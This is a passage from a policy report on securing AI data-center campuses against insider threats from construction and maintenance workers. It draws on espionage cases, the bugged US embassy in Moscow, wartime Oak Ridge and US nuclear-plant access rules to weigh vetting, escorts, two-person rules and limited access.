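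The missing deadline affects staffing. At the council's rate, a core of 265 people would produce about 12 alerts a year. If the site withdrew unescorted access during every open case, an average of two people would be unavailable at a time if each case took 60 days, or six if each took six months. A workforce of 8,000 cleared builders would produce about 360 alerts a year, with 60 to 180 people barred from unescorted access at a time. Most sites would probably let people keep working until an adjudicator acted, which avoids the staffing problem but leaves the security risk in place.

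### The record of caught spies

Most Americans caught spying had already passed the government's checks. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017), a study for a Pentagon research center, covers 209 people who committed espionage-related offenses between 1947 and 2015. When they began, 138 held a clearance, 62 did not, and the status of nine is unknown.

| Clearance when spying began | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
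|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret, with or without SCI | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Secret or Confidential | 13 | 19 | 11 |
| None | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| Unknown | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Cleared people have far more opportunity to spy, and the study can't include spies whom nobody caught or applicants whom the government turned away, so these figures don't show that cleared people are more likely to do it. The rise in uncleared offenders also doesn't show that clearances matter less, because many of the 62 had an accomplice with access, stole the material, or remembered it from an earlier job. Some had jobs like those at a construction site. The occupations listed for offenders since 1990 include "laborer and escort" and menial work that let someone observe military installations.

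The record suggests that most cleared offenders began spying after investigators had approved them. An investigation before hiring can't detect contact with a foreign embassy that happens ten years later. Since 1990, about half of these offenders began at 40 or older, and 60 percent volunteered. *Treason 101*, an older government guide, found that about three-quarters of the cleared Americans arrested over a 20-year period had volunteered or joined a close friend who had.

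But some spies were hostile from the start. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Rita Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student, and she recruited another student, Ana Belen Montes. In 1985 both traveled secretly to Cuba, where their training included practice polygraph tests. Initial vetting could have stopped both women but did not. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba and spied for about 17 years.

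Experts disagree about how much a better investigation could have found. *Psychology of Espionage*, an article published by the CIA, lists three conditions for spying: a dysfunctional personality, a crisis and an easy opportunity. If spies usually have a dysfunctional personality, a careful interviewer might notice it before they are hired. According to NOIR4USA, the psychiatrist David Charney found that most spies had been essentially normal, trustworthy people who later made very bad choices. On either account, the crisis or the bad choices often come after hiring, so checks during employment deserve more weight than they got under the old system.

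### Two cleared workers who took secrets

Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer, worked in Hawaii as a contractor specializing in planning and cyber defense. He had a Top Secret clearance and access to SCI. In June 2011, aged 59, he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defense conference, and they began an affair. Bishop took classified documents home to help answer her research questions. According to Herbig, he gave her information on nuclear war plans, early-warning radar and missile defense. He had to report foreign contacts, but he put a masculine version of her name on the form. The FBI arrested him in March 2013.

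Edward Snowden, also a cleared contractor in Hawaii, had administered computer systems for the NSA. He copied a great many classified files, carried them out of the building and gave them to journalists, who began publishing in June 2013. He said he acted because he opposed government surveillance.

| Safeguard | What it missed with Bishop | What it missed with Snowden |
|---|---|---|
| Background investigation | Probably came before the affair | Found nothing that barred him |
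| Reinvestigation every five years or more | The case lasted 21 months | He left before another was due |
| Automated record checks, not yet in general use | An affair creates no police or credit record | A change of political opinion creates none either |
| Duty to report | He disguised the woman's name | He had no reason to report his own plan |
| Limited access | He could take papers home | An administrator could reach files unrelated to the job |
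| Two-person rule | Nobody had to approve removing papers | Administrators could copy files alone |

Today's continuous vetting would probably not have caught Bishop or Snowden early, unless an analyst had connected Bishop's private life with his travel or contacts. A bag search at the exit might have stopped Bishop, and a block on removable storage might have stopped Snowden. Snowden's case is closer to the risk at an AI campus, because people who maintain machines often need broad technical permissions but don't need to read the data on them. After Snowden's leaks, the NSA introduced a two-person rule for its system administrators.

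### A base-rate example

Even a good test gives mostly false alarms when what it tests for is rare. Nobody knows how many hostile people would apply to build an AI campus, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose four of 8,000 builders work for a foreign intelligence service. The detection rate is the share of those four whom vetting flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the other 7,996 whom it flags.

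| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Hostile workers flagged, on average | Honest workers flagged | Chance that at least one hostile worker gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 1 | 160 | Over 99% |
| 50% | 2% | 2 | 160 | 94% |
| 50% | 10% | 2 | 800 | 94% |
| 90% | 10% | 3.6 | 800 | 34% |
| 90% | 20% | 3.6 | 1,599 | 34% |

In the second row, only one in 81 flagged workers is hostile. Vetting halves the number of spies on average, but at least one still gets in 94 percent of the time, because the chance of catching all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. The table also assumes that each spy is detected independently of the others. If all four use the same cover story and it works, none of them may be caught.

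A stricter standard usually catches more spies but also raises more false alarms. Moving from the second row to the fourth cuts the chance of a spy getting in to about a third, but 640 more honest workers lose the job. If the process rejects a tenth of honest applicants, the owner has to vet nearly 8,900 people to fill 8,000 posts. That would be a serious problem with waits of half a year and few cleared tradespeople to hire. The owner could avoid part of the problem by giving flagged workers jobs in the power yard or on the shell.

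Strict vetting is much more practical for the core. Suppose one of 265 applicants is hostile. With 90 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms, vetting would flag about 26 honest people, and the hostile applicant would have a one-in-ten chance of getting in. An owner recruiting nationwide can replace 26 people. Real detection rates may be far below 90 percent, but at any detection rate, equally strict vetting flags fewer honest people when it applies to a small group.

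The example covers only people who are hostile when they apply. Someone who becomes hostile in their fifth year was an honest worker when hired, so passing them counts as a correct test result.

### Deterrence, pairs and limited access

A defender of vetting could accept all this and argue that vetting is also meant as a deterrent. Some people never apply because they expect the investigation to find something. Those who do apply must answer questions under threat of prosecution, agree to monitoring, and report foreign contacts for as long as they hold the clearance. Bishop submitted a false form despite that duty, but the form also gave investigators a lie to find. Deterrence is hard to measure because people who decide not to apply leave no record, and it probably works better on opportunists than on trained agents.

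Monitoring also works only if someone acts on what it finds. Aaron Alexis, who worked for a defense contractor, passed repeated background investigations. Herbig recounts that he consulted medical and security staff about his mental health within a month before he shot 12 people dead at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. Because the warning had already reached people who might have acted on it, faster database searches would not fix this kind of failure, but a clear reporting line from supervisors to the security office might.

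The two-person rule is useful because it doesn't depend on knowing who is hostile. Suppose vetting stops half of hostile applicants for the core, and a partner stops 70 percent of attempted thefts. A hostile applicant then has a 50 percent chance of success against vetting alone, 30 percent against a partner alone, and 15 percent against both. If someone becomes hostile after hiring, the earlier investigation no longer helps, but a partner still stops 70 percent of attempts. Both rates are assumptions, and the partner's rate would be much lower for an altered chip that looks normal.

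Both members of a pair can miss the same problem. In August 2007, Air Force crews in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people who were supposed to check the missiles skipped or missed the checks, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed. This was an accident, not an insider attack, but it shows that adding people doesn't help much if each relies on the others. A partner can also be an accomplice. Of the offenders since 1990 in Herbig's data who were recruited, 40 percent were recruited by family or friends. A site should therefore choose the pairs itself, change them often, and avoid pairing relatives or close friends.

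Limiting access is more dependable than vetting, because workers can't copy weights if none of the machines they can reach expose them. It also helps against carelessness, which vetting does little to prevent. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports more than 800 security violations at cleared contractors' sites in fiscal 2025. Nearly 60 percent were "data spills", according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*, and many of those were probably accidental.

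For the protected area, an owner with limited money should probably first pay to remove readable data from the machines technicians touch, then pay for two-person teams on the few jobs where that is impossible. Vetting still matters for the people in those teams, because two hostile custodians could defeat both measures.

### Privacy and fairness

Vetting collects the information that a foreign service would want for blackmail. In 2015, two breaches of government systems exposed sensitive data, including vetting files on more than 22 million people, according to Czyz. An AI company that asks its technicians to complete a Private SF-86 would create a smaller target of the same kind. The company could reduce the harm from a breach by deleting most of the answers once it has made a decision and keeping the rest off its ordinary network, but continuous checks still require it to keep some personal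 data for years.

Workers may also object that an arrest is not a conviction, and that debt often reflects low pay or illness. The government's guidelines allow for both, at least on paper, and DCSA's analysts are supposed to confirm that a record belongs to the right person. Delays weaken this protection more than the rules do. By the time DCSA clears an electrician of a mistaken alert, he or she may already have lost a place on the next project. A deadline for resolving alerts, a right to see the accusation where that is safe, and paid work outside the protected area in the meantime would address much of the complaint.

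Foreign ties raise the hardest question about fairness in vetting. *Treason 101* defends asking about them and reports that 39 percent of Americans arrested for espionage had foreign connections. That figure means little unless we know what share of loyal cleared workers also had such connections. Secrecy News reports that 65 percent of the American spies in a 2008 study were native-born. The Cato Institute (2021) estimates that about one in 2.2 million foreign-born residents per year committed an espionage-related crime and was discovered. The true rate is higher because some spies go undetected, and a leading AI company would attract more spies than an average employer.

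Even if the risk at an AI campus were a thousand times Cato's estimate, it would be about one in 2,200 a year, so a ban on foreign-born staff would exclude more than 2,000 honest people for each spy it kept out in a year. Questions about particular relationships, such as a parent whom a foreign government could threaten, are easier to defend than a rule about birthplace. They also apply to native-born workers such as Bishop, who got into trouble through someone he met at a conference.

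## How partly cleared workforces have built secure sites

Governments have had trusted and untrusted workers put up buildings together, and vetting statistics can't show how that turns out. The best-documented attempt is the US embassy in Moscow. Records of other projects are less detailed, but they help show when it is enough to watch builders, limit what they know or secure a site after they leave.

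### Soviet builders in Moscow

In December 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on terms for building new embassies in each other's capitals. According to *About the Embassy*, a short official history from the U.S. Embassy in Moscow, the Soviet side would build the foundations and frame of the American office building with materials it supplied. Soviet workers would then install most other systems under American supervision, using materials the Americans chose. Only Americans would finish the interior of the top four floors.

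An AI campus that cleared only the crews enclosing its sensitive rooms would divide the work in much the same way. US intelligence agencies also expected to neutralize any listening devices they found, so in effect they planned to secure the building after it was built.

Construction of the new US embassy in Moscow began in 1979. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987), 20 to 30 Seabees, members of the US Navy's construction force, watched 600 to 800 Soviet laborers. Seabees had taken on this role in the 1960s because the Marine guards at earlier projects in Moscow and Warsaw didn't know enough about building to recognize suspicious work, according to Stars and Stripes' *From bugs to bombs, little-known Seabee unit protects US embassies from threats*.

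The Seabees couldn't watch some of the most important work, because Soviet factories cast the concrete parts off-site with no American present. At the site itself, perimeter sensors and cameras soon stopped working after what the committee called "mishaps". The Americans had no effective system for checking badges or holding crews to a daily work plan. Their blueprints named nearly every office, so Soviet planners knew which rooms mattered. A State Department official later admitted to Congress that the American supervisors had worked without security clearances for most of the project.

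The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used the building's frame as part of its listening system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) describes altered steel reinforcing bars that served as transmitters, devices where beams met, and a power source hidden in a wall. Workers also threw loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse scanners, and laid darker bricks in the facade to spell "CCCP", the Russian initials of the Soviet Union.

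### Six years of warnings

The Americans learned of the bugging long before they stopped it. The Senate committee dates the first clear warnings to 1979. Representative Henry Hyde, then the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, credits a Soviet defector, Victor Sheymov, with revealing the strategy in 1980 (Hyde 1990, *Embassy Moscow*). *Seabee Museum unveils Cold War artifact from Moscow Bug House* (Verbis 2025) reports that the Seabees noticed irregularities as the precast columns went up. In 1982 an NSA team examined the building and found it full of weaknesses.

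The State Department let Soviet crews keep working on the new US embassy in Moscow until August 1985, when the building was about 65 percent complete. The watchers detected something suspicious, even though each had 20 to 40 laborers to watch. The larger failure was not acting on the warnings while removing a column was still fairly easy. The Senate committee found that the Americans had been unwilling to put security ahead of the pace of construction.

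After the lockout, search teams worked around the clock in silence, often in the cold and dark, in case the devices were active. They found a great many but couldn't show that they had found them all. Hyde reported that removing devices had made engineers worry about the strength of the structure. A determined builder might also let searchers find a few devices so that they would stop looking. Searchers couldn't assume that old devices had stopped working, since microphones that had apparently been in the US consulate in Leningrad for decades still worked.

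In December 1991 the head of the KGB gave the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, the plans of the bugging system in the new US embassy building in Moscow, along with some of the equipment. Strauss replied that people would assume the KGB had held back a quarter of the bugs, so the plans couldn't restore trust in the building.

Soviet labor didn't save much money. The State Department had expected the whole complex to cost $75 million to $100 million, according to GAO's *Overseas Construction* (1987), but Congress had appropriated $192 million by March 1987. GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1987) attributes the higher cost to inflation, added requirements, security changes and delays by the Soviet contractor, which lacked skilled workers and couldn't deliver materials on time. Security changes were the most expensive revisions to the American firms' contracts.

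### Rebuilding with cleared Americans

Replacing the Soviet crews was difficult. When the State Department first brought in American contractors, 19 of the 42 it hired had no industrial security clearance. One firm supplied 16 workers and had to send seven home because they lacked the right clearances.

Deciding what to do with the shell took much longer. The Senate committee wanted to demolish it. In 1990 the State Department put the cost of demolition and rebuilding at $270 million, most of it for security, while three alternatives ranged from $222 million to $336 million (GAO 1990, *U.S. Embassy, Moscow*). Under the final plan, builders took the eight-story Soviet block down to the sixth-floor slab, then added four new floors and a penthouse. The fifth floor became a transition to the secure area above.

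A 1992 agreement with Russia let American builders use American materials and an American design. The designer and the construction consortium held Top Secret clearances. Workers had to sign secrecy oaths, and armed US guards escorted materials and furniture from Finland. The sources don't give the number of workers or show whether every laborer was individually cleared.

Demolition began in January 1997, 11 years and five months after the lockout. Cleared firms then took about three years and four months to get the building ready for use, in May 2000. Congress appropriated $240 million for the rebuilding, nearly four times the $65 million originally budgeted for the office building, without adjusting for inflation. The embassy's total cost exceeded $370 million.

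This project is good evidence that a cleared workforce can complete a difficult building in a hostile capital, but weaker evidence that the clearances made the building secure, because the design, the materials and their transport were also controlled. The State Department also accepted the risk that devices might remain on the lower floors, and put public and less sensitive work there.

Hyde had warned that the KGB could benefit from bugging even offices that held no classified papers. Ordinary conversations reveal schedules, quarrels and personal weaknesses, which help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to recruit. An AI company faces the same problem if it leaves its repair schedulers and escorts in an unprotected office building.

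The old embassy next door also showed the limits of clearing people. In December 1986 Sergeant Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard who had become involved with a Russian woman while serving in Moscow, admitted helping the KGB. A court-martial later convicted him of espionage. Investigators initially feared that guards had let Soviet agents into the most secret rooms, but no court established that. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted that the alarm system depended on a single Marine at the main guard post. It recommended limiting guards' tours to six to nine months and giving them polygraph tests when they left.

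### American builders in Washington

The Soviet Union also relied on builders from a rival country for its new embassy in Washington. About 30 Soviet personnel watched an average of 100 American workers a day. They insisted that concrete be poured on site, inspected all materials before use, and often stopped work if they had questions. They held crews to a set daily schedule and checked badges strictly. Their plans labeled rooms only as office space, and they changed the blueprints without warning while architects were bidding.

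*Building the One Where Diplomats Place Walls*, a press article, reports that these controls included identity checks at the gate that sometimes lasted 30 minutes. According to a planner on the project, the Soviets had tightened access in response to American delays over permits, so security was not the only reason for the delays at the gate. If 6,000 builders on an AI campus each lost half an hour a day, the owner would lose 3,000 hours of work daily, worth about $120,000 at $40 an hour.

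In 1987 Soviet officials showed reporters listening devices that they said they had found in the new buildings. If so, close inspection caught at least some attempts at bugging, but it didn't cover the ground underneath. American newspapers reported in 2001 that the FBI and the NSA had dug a tunnel beneath the compound, and that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, had told the Soviets about it.

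The two embassies also give a rough idea of how many observers a large project needs. The earlier estimate for an AI campus was that 1,500 people would work inside the future protected area at the peak. At the ratio the Americans used in Moscow, 38 to 75 observers would watch them. At the ratio the Soviets used in Washington, 450 would, which is more than the 265 permanent staff in the cleared core. Watching all 6,000 builders at the Soviet ratio would require 1,800 observers.

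An owner could reduce those numbers by watching only work that another crew is about to cover. The Soviet practice of pouring concrete on site is harder to copy. AI campuses depend on factory-built equipment, including switchgear, pump units and complete racks of chips, and assembling all of it under observation would be slow and expensive. The owner would instead have to send inspectors to the factories, dismantle a random sample of units, and then protect the shipments.

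### Ignorance at wartime Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project, the US program that built the first atomic bombs, relied heavily on withholding knowledge from its workers. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, tens of thousands of people built and ran plants to enrich uranium, and most didn't know what the plants were for. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says the Army first planned a town for about 13,000 people, then raised the figure to between 40,000 and 45,000 by the summer of 1943.

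The Army checked workers' backgrounds, more deeply for some jobs than for others. It limited their movements with fences, guards and badges, and told them only what their tasks required. This system, called compartmentation, let people do useful work without understanding it. At the Y-12 plant, for example, young women ran the uranium separators by keeping needles on dials within set limits.

Restricted Data, a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein, describes what such workers could see. Railroad cars arrived full and always left empty. A woman who worked in the laundry couldn't make sense of her job. Rumors spread, including one that Eleanor Roosevelt was creating a model socialist community, and security officers recorded them. Keeping workers ignorant seems to have worked quite well against gossip, because most had little of value to tell.

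It didn't stop leaks altogether. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) quotes a declassified official history that records more than 1,500 cases of project information reaching unauthorized people. It also records about 100 suspected espionage cases and 200 suspected sabotage cases. These figures cover the whole Manhattan Project, not only Oak Ridge. By a common estimate, about half a million people worked on the project at some point, which would mean about three known leaks per 1,000 people. At that rate, there would be 24 leaks among 8,000 builders. Many of the wartime cases were probably careless talk, and the count excludes leaks that went undetected.

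Trained spies were a harder problem. Ray Smith, a historian of Y-12, names two spies who worked at Oak Ridge, Al Slack and George Koval. Slack, a chemist, later admitted passing information about a conventional explosive from an earlier job. Koval was a Soviet military intelligence agent whom the US Army had drafted and sent to Oak Ridge, where his safety job, monitoring radiation, took him through many of the buildings.

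Fire-alarm inspectors, safety officers and controls technicians on an AI campus similarly see more of the site than most engineers, though they may rank low on a list of sensitive jobs because they handle no secrets. An owner should consider how many separate areas a job gives access to, as well as what the worker does in each.

The Army also overestimated its success at stopping espionage. Soviet agents had penetrated the project, but its internal history, written in 1944, claimed that investigators had kept any substantial information from reaching foreign spies (Aftergood 2014, *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). An AI company that has found no spies among its builders shouldn't take that as proof that there were none.

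There is no good estimate of what the secrecy cost. Building Oak Ridge's plants and housing cost about $1.32 billion, or 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget, according to HowStuffWorks' *Oak Ridge, Tennessee*, but most of that would have been spent even without secrecy.

### Two recent projects

The Uranium Processing Facility at Y-12 is a modern project with a serious labor problem. It will replace a 1945 building that processes uranium for nuclear weapons and naval fuel. In March 2020 officials reported that it was on schedule and within its $6.5 billion budget (GAO 2020, *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise*). By December 2024 the approved cost had risen to $10.35 billion, and the date for full operation had slipped from 2026 to 2034.

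GAO's *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) lists a shortage of available workers among the main causes of the project's cost increase. The project had to pay unplanned bonuses to hire and keep people. Labor and procurement problems together added more than $330 million by July 2022, about 9 percent of the total increase. Poor contractor performance added more, including about $770 million in extra subcontractor costs. Reviewers also warned that the new schedule relied on overtime from the start, which would make it hard to add labor if the work fell behind.

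There seems to be no public figure for how many of the facility's craft workers hold clearances, so it is unclear whether clearance rules caused the shortage. But the project's labor and procurement problems cost about 35 times the $9.4 million estimated earlier for giving Secret clearances to 8,000 builders and their replacements.

There is better evidence from embassy construction that clearance rules limit hiring. In GAO's *Embassy Construction*, contractors said that finding and keeping cleared American workers was a significant challenge. They also reported losing money on 42 percent of the contracts they had performed, though they faced other difficulties too, including short schedules, remote sites and foreign governments.

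Y-12's West End Protected Area Reduction project shifts part of the site's inner security fence so that cleanup crews can work on old buildings outside it. An AI campus could likewise move its security boundary so that a hall emptied for a refit is outside it.

The NSA's Utah Data Center ought to be the closest precedent, because it is a large computing site for an intelligence agency. In 2012 *Wired* reported that contractors with top-secret clearances were building it. No official source appears to confirm that individual workers held these clearances, and the report may refer only to the companies' facility clearances.

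Construction of the NSA's Utah Data Center started in January 2011. The agency's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011) quoted a senator who promised 5,000 to 10,000 jobs during construction and development. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Corps Plays Role in Cybersecurity* (2011) put the cost at $1.5 billion and the expected permanent staff at 100 to 200. The center needs 65 megawatts of power, according to Army Technology, or about a fifteenth as much as a one-gigawatt campus.

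The NSA also divided the work between a Utah state authority, which provided the utilities, and the Army Corps of Engineers, which handled the main building under a separate contract (NSA). The agency could have set different staffing rules for the two parts, but the split doesn't show that it did. Without knowing the rules, we can't count Utah as a success for cleared builders or any other staffing plan.

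*The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2013 that electrical failures during testing at the Utah site had destroyed equipment ten times in 13 months and delayed the opening by a year. The reports didn't suggest sabotage, though it could have gone unnoticed among so many ordinary failures.

The Corps is planning another building at the site, according to a federal notice reproduced by FedOps. If the government publishes the project's staffing terms, they could show how the NSA controls construction workers next to an operating data center.

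### How each project bought security

The table leaves out Utah and the Uranium Processing Facility because the clearance status of their builders is unclear.

| Project | Who built it | Main protection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow embassy, 1979–1985 | 600–800 Soviet laborers | A few observers, with a plan to deal with devices later | Unfit for secret work |
| Soviet embassy in Washington | About 100 American workers a day | Close watching and inspected materials | Devices reportedly found, and a reported tunnel underneath |
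| Moscow embassy, 1997–2000 | Firms with Top Secret clearances | Clearances, guarded materials and new upper floors | In use from 2000 |
| Wartime Oak Ridge | Tens of thousands of Americans | Withheld knowledge, badges and background checks | Most workers never knew the purpose, but spies got in |

Every project combined several methods, so the table can't isolate the effect of clearances. The closest comparison is between the two periods of construction in Moscow, but the second project changed almost everything. The Washington embassy suggests that closely watching untrusted builders can work, but it had only 100 of them a day and managers who were willing to stop the job.

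### What an AI campus can borrow

Building a site first and securing it later suits an AI campus better than it suited the Moscow embassy. A data hall has few conversations to overhear, the owner can encrypt the machines' traffic, and much of the cabling and pipework runs in the open, where inspectors can follow it. An owner can therefore let ordinary crews build the shell, then inspect it before bringing in the model weights.

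The owner must decide in advance what to do if the inspection finds something. In Moscow, officials kept adding floors to a building they already had reason to distrust. An owner with billions of dollars' worth of chips and no hall to put them in would be strongly tempted to do the same. The construction contract should let the security manager stop work and order a wall opened, because otherwise surveillance technicians may only be able to record what went wrong. It should also say who pays for the delay.

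Because these sites replace equipment often, a compromised server, unlike a bugged column, may leave the campus within a few years. But each new generation of chips gives an attacker another chance, and the owner must eventually put the weights on working machines. An inspection at the end of construction covers the building but not equipment that arrives later.

This method is least suited to construction beside running machines. In Moscow, diplomats worked for years in cramped offices in the old embassy while builders replaced the upper floors of the new one. An AI company could likewise put each expansion in a separate building with its own power, cooling controls and entrance, and connect it only after inspection. It would have to pay for some duplicate equipment. A refit inside a running building would still need cleared crews, escorts or an emptied hall.

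Because companies now announce their campuses, owners can't realistically hide a site's purpose from builders, but hiding details can still help. Owners can label every hall the same way on the drawings, as the Soviets did with their offices, and decide after construction which halls will hold the most valuable model weights.

Suppose a campus has 20 identical halls and the owner picks two at random for secure work. An attacker who has tampered with three halls has only a 28 percent chance of having hit at least one of the two (1 − 17/20 × 16/19). If the drawings had labeled the secure halls, the attacker could have gone straight to them. The owner would have to build all 20 halls to the same standard, which costs more. Random choice also does not protect against a supplier that has altered the same component in every hall.

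## How outside technicians maintain secure sites elsewhere

Outside technicians keep returning to a site for as long as it runs, long after the builders have left. US nuclear power plants vet large temporary crews without giving them security clearances. The nuclear weapons laboratories run classified supercomputers with help from the machines' suppliers. Microsoft let engineers in China maintain Pentagon cloud systems through American escorts, until a news investigation exposed the practice in 2025.

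### Refueling crews at nuclear plants

A US power reactor shuts down every 18 to 24 months so that crews can replace part of its fuel and make repairs that can't be done while it runs. A plant with a permanent staff of roughly 500 to 800 commonly brings in about 1,000 extra workers for one of these outages. NukeWorker's *Fall 2026 Outage Data* (2026) lists 22 US refuelings completed by early November and puts the average length of the season's completed outages at 24 days.

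Many of these workers travel from plant to plant. Westinghouse's *Fall Outage 2026 Opportunities* (2026), a recruiting list for radiation-protection crews, shows a 24-day outage starting on 12 October at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and a 29-day outage starting on 6 November at Watts Bar in Tennessee. A technician could work both, with a day in between for travel.

Escorting a crew of this size would be very expensive. If 1,000 temporary workers were split evenly between two 12-hour shifts, seven days a week, with one escort for every five, the plant would need 100 escorts per shift. Covering every shift would take 420 full-time escorts at 40 hours a week, a number equal to most of the permanent staff at a small plant. Plants therefore vet most outage workers for unescorted access and keep escorts for people on short visits.

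### Vetting without clearances

Nuclear power plants vet workers under 10 CFR 73.56. After the September 2001 attacks, the government ordered plants to investigate workers more thoroughly, and a 2009 rule made the stricter program permanent. The current text, eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, requires "high assurance" that each person with unescorted access is trustworthy and reliable. It also covers anyone who could affect a plant's safety or security electronically, even from another site.

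A contractor may carry out the checks on its own employees, but only the plant can grant access. The worker first gives written consent and fills in a personal history. The investigator then:

- confirms the worker's identity, including the immigration status of a foreign national
- contacts employers from the past three years, including every employer in the last year
- reviews the worker's full credit history
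- questions references who are not close relatives
- obtains a criminal record based on fingerprints

The worker also takes a standard psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist interviews anyone whose answers raise a concern, and everyone in certain critical jobs. A reviewing official at the plant then weighs the whole file. The official can't grant a first-time applicant access until every check is complete, so there is no equivalent of an interim clearance. The rule doesn't require US citizenship.

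The rule sets no deadline for approval, and there seems to be no official average for how long it takes. Information in the file can be used for a decision for only 30 days, and the investigator must turn to another source if an employer hasn't answered within three business days, which suggests that approval usually takes weeks. By comparison, a contractor's Secret clearance takes 197 days on average.

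Approval is faster still for people who already work in the industry, because plants can rely on one another's checks and share the results through a common database. How much new checking a worker needs depends on how long they have been away.

| Time since the worker last had access | What the next plant must do |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Get consent, update the personal history and confirm identity |
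| 31 to 365 days | Update the file, with up to five business days after restoring access to finish the employment check |
| More than one year but less than three | Check the whole period since the last access and repeat the psychological assessment |
| Three years or more, or never | Complete every check |

Plants also use the same system to share damaging information about workers. A plant that learns such information must report it the same day to every other plant where the worker has access. If one plant rejects someone, that person can't enter any other plant's protected area, even with an escort, without first passing the full initial process. The escort rules for classified sites described earlier have no such ban. If an AI campus copied only those rules, a person who failed the company's vetting could return the next month as a vendor's technician and enter with an escort.

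### Watching people after approval

Everyone with unescorted access must learn to recognize worrying behavior in colleagues, pass an exam on it and take a refresher about once a year. They report concerns to a supervisor or the reviewing official. The official withdraws access during the inquiry if there is reason to doubt the person. Workers must also report their own arrests promptly, and the official must reconsider their access on the day the report arrives. Continuous vetting for cleared contractors has no comparable deadline for resolving an alert.

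Criminal and credit checks recur every five years, or every three for guards, reactor operators, network administrators and some others. Supervisors review each worker annually. At least every 31 days, a manager must reapprove the list of people allowed into each vital area, which contains the equipment most important to safety. An AI company could easily adopt that rule for its data halls. It would take technicians off the access list when they no longer have work there, even if they have done nothing wrong.

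Workers who lose access can learn the reasons, add information and ask for an impartial internal review, but they stay out during the review. They can also request the information behind the decision, although the plant may withhold the names of people who supplied it to protect coworkers who report something. This procedure includes part of the appeal process that company vetting at AI sites would need.

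A companion rule, 10 CFR 73.55, covers visitors. The plant confirms their identity, logs the visit and issues a badge showing that the holder needs an escort. The escort must have unescorted access to every area on the route, a way to call security, and general familiarity with any work the visitor does, which is a lower standard than the "technical competence" NIST asks for. Each plant sets its own ratio of visitors to escorts. The regulator once proposed a limit of ten visitors per escort in the protected area and five in vital areas. The limit of five matches the ratio assumed earlier for an AI campus.

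### Failures and a weaker rule

Sharif Mobley, a laborer from New Jersey, passed background checks and worked for contractors at several US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, mostly during outages. In 2010 Yemen arrested him as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. No evidence emerged that he had damaged a plant, and he may have become an extremist only after some of the checks. His case still shows that a temporary worker with dangerous loyalties can move between plants that share a vetting system, because each plant relies partly on the previous plant's approval.

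Known sabotage is rare. In 1979, long before the present rule, two trainee operators at the Surry plant in Virginia poured caustic soda over fresh fuel, saying they wanted to expose poor security. In 2014 someone at the Doel plant in Belgium drained the oil from a steam turbine, which wrecked it and kept the reactor shut for about four months. Investigators never publicly identified the culprit. Belgium has its own vetting system, so the Doel case isn't evidence about how well the American one works, but a turbine is a fair comparison for the cooling and power equipment at an AI campus.

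Drug tests at nuclear plants provide better statistics. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule, draws on about 35 years of results. Contractors and vendors tested positive two to three times as often as the plants' own employees. Each year, 25 to 30 percent of violations were attempts to cheat the test, usually by handing over a sample that didn't come from the worker's body. These results concern drugs, not espionage, but they show that contractors and vendors are harder to vet than employees. They also show that some people prepare for a test they know is coming, and a trained agent would probably prepare more carefully.

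The observation program also probably works less well on temporary staff. A supervisor's annual review reveals little about someone who stays 24 days, and colleagues can't notice a change in a person they met last week. A traveling crew that stays together from one plant to the next is easier to watch. The table also shows that a worker returning after a few months can be inside for five business days before the employment check is finished, or ten if the delay is outside the plant's control. Ten business days is two weeks, more than half of an average outage.

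The proposed rule would loosen several of these checks. Plants would no longer repeat credit checks, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has found that they add little to what criminal-record updates and behavioral observation reveal. Plants that enroll workers in an automatic alert service such as the FBI's Rap Back could do fewer periodic record checks. Audits of contractors' vetting services would take place every two years instead of every year.

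The regulator was responding to a 2025 presidential order to cut unnecessary burdens, so its judgment about credit checks was not based purely on security. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the package as a whole would save owners money but leave plants more vulnerable to attack. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October. In *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, Hale (2026) described a different measure as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.

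Two of the proposed changes are useful for staffing new AI campuses. Both follow exemptions that the regulator granted at Vogtle in Georgia, where two new reactors were under construction. One would let the owner escort construction workers instead of enrolling them in a drug-testing program, which suits people who are on site only briefly. The other would delay the full access program until just before workers load fuel into the reactor, because fresh fuel in storage poses little danger. An AI company would need its full program in place before model weights arrive, because they are worth stealing as soon as they are on site.

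### How far an AI company could copy the nuclear model

The nuclear system solves several problems that company vetting has at AI sites. Nobody needs a government sponsor, foreign nationals can qualify, and a vendor technician doesn't have to repeat the full vetting for every customer. If ten campuses separately vetted the same 500 technicians, they would need 5,000 full investigations. A shared system would need 500, plus short updates when technicians moved between campuses.

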